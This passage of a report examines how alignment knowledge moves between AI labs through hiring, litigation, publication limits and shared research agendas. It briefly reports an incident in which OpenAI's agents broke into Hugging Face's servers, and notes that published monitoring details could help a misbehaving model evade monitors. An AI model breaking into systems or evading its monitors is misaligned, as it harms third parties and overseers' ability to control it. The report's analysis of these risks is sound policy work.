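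Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, alleges much more about the hiring company. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple says two former employees used its information to help OpenAI develop hardware and to learn more from Apple staff during job interviews. Apple also says the two coached new recruits on how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple. In August, Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

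OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that Apple's complaint has merit (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees*). It has agreed not to use the disputed information and to let investigators copy the contents of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*). On October 13 Judge Edward Davila ordered it to produce some records quickly. A day later OpenAI made a similar accusation, that a former employee had given Apple files about an unreleased AI product (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Late that month the court ordered OpenAI to hand over more details about its recruiting and its employees' devices (AppleInsider, 2026, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*), but these orders did not decide whether anyone had stolen anything.

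Apple's case is about consumer devices, and neither of xAI's cases depended on an alignment technique. But Apple's allegation about interviews would apply equally to AI research. A lab could interview ten of a competitor's researchers, hire one, and learn something from all ten. If Apple wins on that point, labs may have to be more careful about what they ask candidates.

### What employees may say

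In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. Within days, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the agreement unless the company had made the same promise to them.

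Former staff could now say publicly that they thought a method was failing or that a company was neglecting it, and people elsewhere can use such opinions when deciding what to work on. Former staff still couldn't describe a training recipe, because their confidentiality agreements stayed in force.

Current employees share knowledge too, and the rules for them are less clear. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI said in a statement that day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News'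 *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

OpenAI has not given specific reasons for firing three safety researchers. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not connect the dismissals with any outside group (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

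The three researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She had the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

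In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the investigation was under way. They denied leaking to the press and asked OpenAI to set out how its employees may work with outside safety groups.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has published neither its evidence nor the rules it says the three researchers broke, and the researchers have reason to defend their conduct. Still, a colleague who reads both accounts would struggle to work out what is safe to tell METR, and may decide to say less. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers, argued that the dismissals exposed the danger of self-policing.

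OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired two researchers for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper. He said the information wasn't secret and that sharing it was normal at the company, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*.

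Before the three researchers dismissed in 2026 joined OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research. By then they had also started a paper together, with authors from across the industry. People who move can keep sharing knowledge with former colleagues for years. This contact is what the dismissals seem most likely to discourage.

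California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some frontier-lab employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their own managers, but it doesn't cover ordinary technical conversations with a nonprofit.

The four outside groups that OpenAI invited to evaluate its models in November work under written agreements. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo's team of six has four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

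Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. The pilot still lets evaluators see more of a frontier lab's training than any paper now reveals. But other labs will mostly learn from the evaluators' reports whether OpenAI's methods worked, and much less about how to use them.

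### What the labs publish

In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in some detail. In its GPT-4 report a year later, the company said it had used RLHF but withheld how it had built the dataset and trained the model, citing competition and safety.

Google tightened its rules on publishing research in stages. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, had told staff that the company would publish discoveries only after turning them into products. In April 2025 current and former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that "strategic" papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo and a tougher internal review. One said they couldn't imagine the company releasing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, under the new rules. Researchers also said DeepMind had held back a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT,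 but a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, including work on interpretability and debate.

Companies can also discourage research before anyone submits it. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI researchers who wanted to publish on the risks of advanced AI felt a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. OpenAI did not respond. In a later dispute, over economic research, OpenAI denied suppressing anything, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

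The labs have said that safety research should be an exception to limits on publication. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less over time but to share more of its safety research. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research that would make models more capable but does publish alignment research. RLHF is hard to classify under either policy because it makes a model both better behaved and more useful.

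No published measure of disclosure seems to cover post-training alone. The closest is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, though the 2025 edition used different criteria. In 2026, Mozilla found that even notable open releases leave out the full data recipe, and companies disclose even less about closed models.

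### Should competitors share alignment methods?

Competition is the simplest reason for secrecy. A lab that publishes its post-training recipe gives away an advantage it paid for. A lab that cares about safety might also argue that falling behind a less careful competitor would make everyone less safe.

The other argument against publication is that alignment work can be misused. A collection of dangerous questions and answers meant to train a model to refuse can also be used to train one to comply. A full account of how a lab monitors its agents could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, avoid the monitor. If Habryka is right that RLHF brought billions of dollars into AI, publishing an alignment method can also speed up the development that its inventors were worried about.

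The case for sharing is that an accident at one lab may hurt people who have never used its products. A company that keeps a better alignment method to itself gets the commercial benefit, while everyone bears the risk from competitors who lack it. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, as when academics corrected the prover-estimator theorem. Some safety measures work only if competitors adopt them together, because a lab that gives up a powerful but hard-to-monitor design alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

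These arguments conflict less for some techniques than for others. A test for deception or a tool for looking inside a model gives competitors little commercial help, and labs publish many of both. A post-training recipe helps competitors a great deal, so labs keep it secret even when part of its purpose is safety. Misuse is a strong reason to withhold harmful data and the details of monitoring, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of comparisons a lab used or how often it retrained its reward model. Labs more likely keep those numbers secret because of competition.

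Labs can also share privately. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their alignment tests on each other's models and published the results, without giving each other their training recipes.

### Which route has narrowed more

Publication has narrowed more since 2022, mainly for the working recipe.

| Kind of knowledge | Through people | Through publication |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Little change | Slower at DeepMind, still common elsewhere |
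| Working recipe | Little change in California, but delays for some DeepMind staff in Britain | Much narrower at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though some open developers publish theirs |
| Data | Always risky to take, and companies are now suing over confidential files | Labs rarely published it, and still rarely do |
| Judgment about what to work on | Former OpenAI staff can speak more freely, but current staff have reason to be more careful | Broader, with Claude's constitution and long posts on research priorities |

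Gilson's argument helps explain the difference. Each lab gains by keeping its recipe secret, even if all of them would learn faster by publishing. California solved this problem for employees by making non-competes unenforceable, but no comparable law covers papers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it lets them leave out trade secrets and doesn't require them to publish training recipes.

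In 2022, a lab that wanted to copy OpenAI's post-training could start with the published paper on it and work out the rest. The newest closed models usually have no such paper, so hiring someone who has done the work is more valuable than it was in 2022.

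## Whether shared staff make research agendas alike

Labs that publish less and hire from one another more may end up thinking alike. If a few early teams supply senior researchers to every lab, the labs may share those teams' methods and assumptions about how AI systems fail. A flaw that those teams didn't think to look for could then be present at every lab.

Sharing a method can make some kinds of failure less likely, though. Suppose five labs each use an alignment method with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If the five methods are unrelated, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails, but only a one in 100,000 chance that they all do. If the labs all use the same method, both chances are 10%. Variety is therefore worse if a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, but much better if the other labs' working systems could help contain it.

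### When more communication makes a group wrong

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, gives an example of a group that would do better if its members talked less. Four medical researchers have an established treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they favor, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both researchers testing it get mildly discouraging results, which occur 40% of the time if it is better and 60% if it is worse.

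Each researcher updates on the *k* bad results they have seen:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{k}$$

The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94. If the two who tested the treatment share their bad results with everyone, *k* is 2, and her odds fall to 0.86, a probability of 46%. The others are even more doubtful. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and further work on the old one can't reveal the mistake. Two bad results in a row happen 16% of the time. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her probability would have been 56%, and she would have run another experiment.

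Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, 10,000 times each. Groups in which people saw only their two neighbors' results found the better option more often than groups in which everyone saw everyone's results, but they took longer. In groups of six, a disappointing round made about four times as many people switch in the fully connected group as in the most reliable one.

Zollman compared an option that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 50.1% of the time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tried bigger differences, more data per round and groups of up to 100. They found that limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data per round and nearly equal options. On easier problems, it only slowed researchers down.

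Alignment research has problems of both kinds. InstructGPT's advantage over its supervised version was too large to miss for long. Whether debate would keep a superhuman system honest is much closer to Zollman's hard case, because few groups work on it and nobody can yet run the decisive experiment. Interpretability researchers may also have turned away from single neurons too early, though the belief behind that turn spread mostly in writing.

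Clear historical examples of too much communication harming research are hard to find. Philosophers often cite the decades in which doctors neglected bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, but others dispute that too much communication was to blame. Laboratory experiments offer some support for the idea. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews several in which volunteers searched for good solutions to a problem, and limiting what they saw of one another's work sometimes improved the group's result.

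The review also describes a situation in which the group needs more information. A bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles, and people take turns drawing three in private and then announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth has drawn two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so the first and fourth people's marbles together include at least as many reds as blues. The second and third guesses add slightly more evidence for red. The fourth person therefore says red, and so does everyone afterwards, even if the bag is mostly blue.

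Frontier labs are often in this position. They can see which methods a competitor uses or drops, but not the results behind the decision. A researcher who has seen those results and then changes jobs could stop the new lab from copying a mistake. So contact between labs can cause premature agreement when they share a few unlucky results, and prevent it when they would otherwise copy one another's choices.

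### What newcomers add

The researchers in Zollman's model never change jobs, but a move would amount to a new line of communication, since people who move often keep in touch with former colleagues. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March 1991) models a single organization with 50 members. Of 30 facts about the world, each member is right about some, wrong about others and has no opinion on the rest. The organization also has official beliefs, which March called its code. At an AI lab, the code might be the standard training procedure and the explanations that new staff hear in their first month.

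In each round, a member who disagrees with the code on some point adopts the code's position with probability *p*₁, and the code moves toward the majority view among members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's. Everyone eventually agrees, though not always on the truth. The organization's final beliefs are more accurate if members are slow to adopt the code, because only members who disagree with the code can improve it.

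Suppose ten members hold a correct belief that contradicts the code. If *p*₁ is 0.9, only about one of them still disagrees with the code after one round. If *p*₁ is 0.1, about nine still disagree after one round and about six after five, so their belief has much more time to change the code.

New recruits can have the same effect. March found that moderate turnover increases an organization's knowledge when members adopt the code quickly but reduces it when they adopt the code slowly, according to *Exploration and Exploitation* (2015), a summary of his paper. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which rebuilt the simulation with more realistic features, also found that a little turnover helped offset fast adoption. In March's model, members learn only through the code, so a recruit can't teach a colleague directly. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation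 model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) included direct teaching and knowledge that nobody can write down, and reported that the results qualified March's conclusions.

In March's model, recruits help because their beliefs are independent of the organization's shared beliefs, which he calls its code. A researcher who moves between two labs with common founders and former colleagues may already hold most of the new lab's beliefs. Such a person can bring a useful technique but adds little variety. Anthropic probably got more variety from Trenton Bricken, who came from a university, or the philosopher Joe Carlsmith than it would have from another OpenAI engineer. AI hiring has become more concentrated in a small share of firms, which may make recruits from outside those firms rarer.

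### What the labs study

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked at what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published on developing AI safely. They included 61 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, according to IAPS, the think tank where they worked. Introducing the review on a forum, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, quoted its warning that three approaches might progress slowly without outside support:

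- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem
- multi-agent safety, which deals with problems that arise when several AI systems interact
- safety by design, which means building systems in a way that rules out some failures from the start.

Shared staff is only one possible explanation for three companies neglecting the same topics. A company also has less reason to pay for research that won't improve its products soon, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that governments, philanthropists and academics might have to support these topics.

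The data are incomplete too. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at DeepMind, said the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output. That would have made DeepMind look less like Anthropic than it was. The review also ends in mid-2024, so it offers little evidence of what the companies study now.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), one of a yearly series, lists active research agendas across the field. Its compilers spent about an hour on each entry and used only public information. A long list like this can show that an idea has someone working on it, but not how evenly people are spread across ideas. One way to measure that is to square each topic's share of the work and add up the results:

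$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

If a field has four topics and each gets 25% of the work, *H* is 0.25. If one topic gets 85% and the others get 5% each, *H* is 0.73. Both fields cover four topics, but the second is much more concentrated.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used this measure and several others on AI papers posted to the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020. Software sorted the papers into more than 500 topics by the words in their abstracts. On most of the measures, the variety of topics grew quickly after 2012 but stopped growing around 2017, even though researchers were posting far more papers. In samples of equal size, papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics than the rest.

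The results for individual organizations were less clear. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organizations, and in most versions of the analysis the difference between companies and the rest was small relative to its uncertainty. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford had some of the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft. Those universities don't depend on selling AI products, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. They train many of the people technology companies hire, which fits the idea that shared staff narrow research. But their researchers also read the same papers as the companies' researchers and often work with them.

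Individual organizations tended to cover slightly more topics over time, even as variety in the whole field stagnated. That could happen if organizations were taking up one another's topics and becoming more alike. Klinger and colleagues didn't track who moved where, and their data end before Anthropic existed, so their study can't show whether researchers changing jobs caused any of this in alignment research.

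### Are training recipes converging?

In 2024 Nathan Lambert compared reports on Meta's Llama 3.1, NVIDIA's Nemotron 340B and Apple's models, and wrote in Interconnects that a new standard recipe for RLHF had emerged. All three companies used models to write much of their training data, filtered it heavily and repeated the training in several rounds. They used different algorithms, but Lambert thought that mattered much less.

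In June 2026 he and Finbarr Timbers, a colleague from the Allen Institute for AI, reviewed newer reports in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. They wrote in their notes that recipes now "fragment into many specialist models". This happens within each lab, which trains separate models for mathematics, programming and other subjects, then merges them into one. Lambert saw the field converging on this approach.

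One way to merge them is Xiaomi's method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, writes an answer, and the specialist in that subject, or teacher, gives its own probabilities for each token. Training reduces the difference:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{w} p_{\text{student}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(w)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}$$

Suppose only two words could come next. The student gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the teacher gives them 50% each. The KL divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19, and it would be zero if the two models agreed. The student gets a correction at every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

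Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, the slides for their conversation, show that not everyone had adopted this.

| Model, 2026 | Developer | How the recipe combines subjects |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo Flash v2, January | Xiaomi | About six specialists, merged by on-policy distillation |
| Kimi K2.5, January | Moonshot | Joint reinforcement learning on text and images; no such merging described |
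| GLM-5, February | Z.ai | Successive stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agents and general use |
| DeepSeek V4, April | DeepSeek | More than ten specialists, merged by on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June | NVIDIA | More than ten specialists, merged the same way in two rounds |
| MAI-Thinking-1, June | Microsoft | Three specialists, merged by fine-tuning on their answers, then more reinforcement learning |

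The labs shared some practical reasons for using specialists. Training one model on mathematics, programming and agent tasks at once eventually makes it worse at some of them. Separate teams can also work on separate specialists, which suits a large company. Labs with these problems could reach similar solutions without hiring each other's staff, and they could read about Xiaomi's in its report.

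Similar training recipes can still differ in their details. Timbers said that during training, Moonshot and Z.ai both changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, but one recommended starting high and lowering it, while the other recommended starting low and raising it.

Timbers also suspected that labs sometimes followed fashion instead of careful tests. For example, a traditional RLHF stage had become unfashionable, but NVIDIA included one for Nemotron 3 Super and reported large gains. Other labs may have had good evidence for dropping theirs, or they may have dropped it mainly because everyone else had.

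All of this comes from companies that publish their recipes, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lambert also warned that two recipes might be more similar in practice than they look, because each company chooses what to describe.

### Other reasons for similarity

Labs could become alike even if nobody ever changed jobs. The possible causes should leave different traces.

| Cause | What it would make alike | What would help tell it apart |
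|---|---|---|
| Shared staff | Unpublished habits, and beliefs about which ideas are dead ends | Two labs grow more alike after people move between them |
| Shared papers | Published methods and vocabulary | Labs with no staff in common adopt them just as quickly |
| Shared funders | Topics at nonprofits and universities | Topics change when grants do, without new hires |
| Shared benchmarks | Methods that raise the scores | Labs differ more on skills that no popular test covers |
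| Commercial pressure | Methods that improve products | Former lab staff choose other topics at nonprofits |
| Chatbot answers in training data | Style and favorite phrases | Models sound alike although their developers use different methods |

Papers alone can explain much of the similarity between research agendas. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All five companies described alignment in terms of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and Chalkidis concluded that the field had hardly moved beyond the framework Askell and colleagues published in 2021. Meta and Alibaba aren't known to have hired anyone from that team. But these terms are broad enough to hide differences, since two companies can both promise harmlessness and disagree about which requests to refuse.

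Similar writing style is even weaker evidence of shared staff. Chatbots may write alike because labelers paste in chatbot answers, but John Schulman also gave Patel a simpler explanation, that people like bullet points and structured answers. He added that labelers usually judge one message at a time, so a long answer that covers everything may look better than a short one that invites a follow-up question. Labs that hired completely different labelers could therefore still end up with similar chatbots.

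Investors can have the same effect on a whole company. Lambert thought most of the big new AI startups would have to do fairly similar things, though he wanted them to take more risks. Timbers pointed out that a company that raises hundreds of millions of dollars at the start has to show results quickly. Zollman's review describes a related problem, in which whoever explores an unpromising idea bears the burden, while everyone benefits if it works. Each lab may therefore explore less than would be best for the field, even if its staff have very different opinions.

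Jan Leike took a research agenda from OpenAI to Anthropic, which is good evidence that a researcher who changes labs can make the two more alike, at least for a time. But Neel Nanda had worked at Anthropic, and his team at DeepMind still gave sparse autoencoders lower priority well before Anthropic announced a similar shift.

A proper test would compare many pairs of labs before and after researchers moved between them, alongside similar pairs with no moves. Suppose two labs' topics overlap by 40% before several researchers move and by 55% two years later. If the overlap between the similar pairs rises from 40% to 50% over the same period, only five of the 15 points could be due to the movers. Even five might overstate their effect, because labs tend to recruit from places whose work they already want to copy. Nobody seems to have run such a test for alignment research. It would need a record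 of labs' unpublished research, where shared staff should matter most.

### What labs gain from being alike

Similar research agendas also have advantages. Researchers who use the same tools can build on one another's work, as five organizations did when they wrote up their circuit-tracing results together. Groups that start from different definitions and software have to repeat much of one another's work before they can add anything.

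Common methods also make results easier to compare. Two labs that run the same test for deception under the same conditions can learn something about their models from a difference in scores, which might only reflect the tests if each lab had designed its own. But if labs treat a shared test as complete, they may all miss whatever it leaves out.

Fixes can also spread faster when labs use similar methods. When Zhipu reported its reward model's bias toward long answers, any lab with a similar reward model had reason to check for the same problem, while a lab with an unrelated method might have learned nothing. This advantage depends on whether someone finds the flaw before it does serious harm and whether their employer lets them tell others.

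Zollman found a similar tradeoff between speed and reliability. His well-connected groups were wrong more often, but when they were right, they reached the answer sooner. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years might accept that tradeoff when fixing a bug in a reward model, because another lab can test the fix in days. The tradeoff is worse when deciding whether a whole approach to alignment will work on systems much smarter than people, since a lab might not get the chance to correct a mistake.

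In March's model, an organization does best when its code (its shared beliefs) changes quickly but its members are slow to adopt it. A lab could apply this by copying a competitor's fix to a method within a week, while giving new recruits more than a few weeks to argue that the method itself is wrong.
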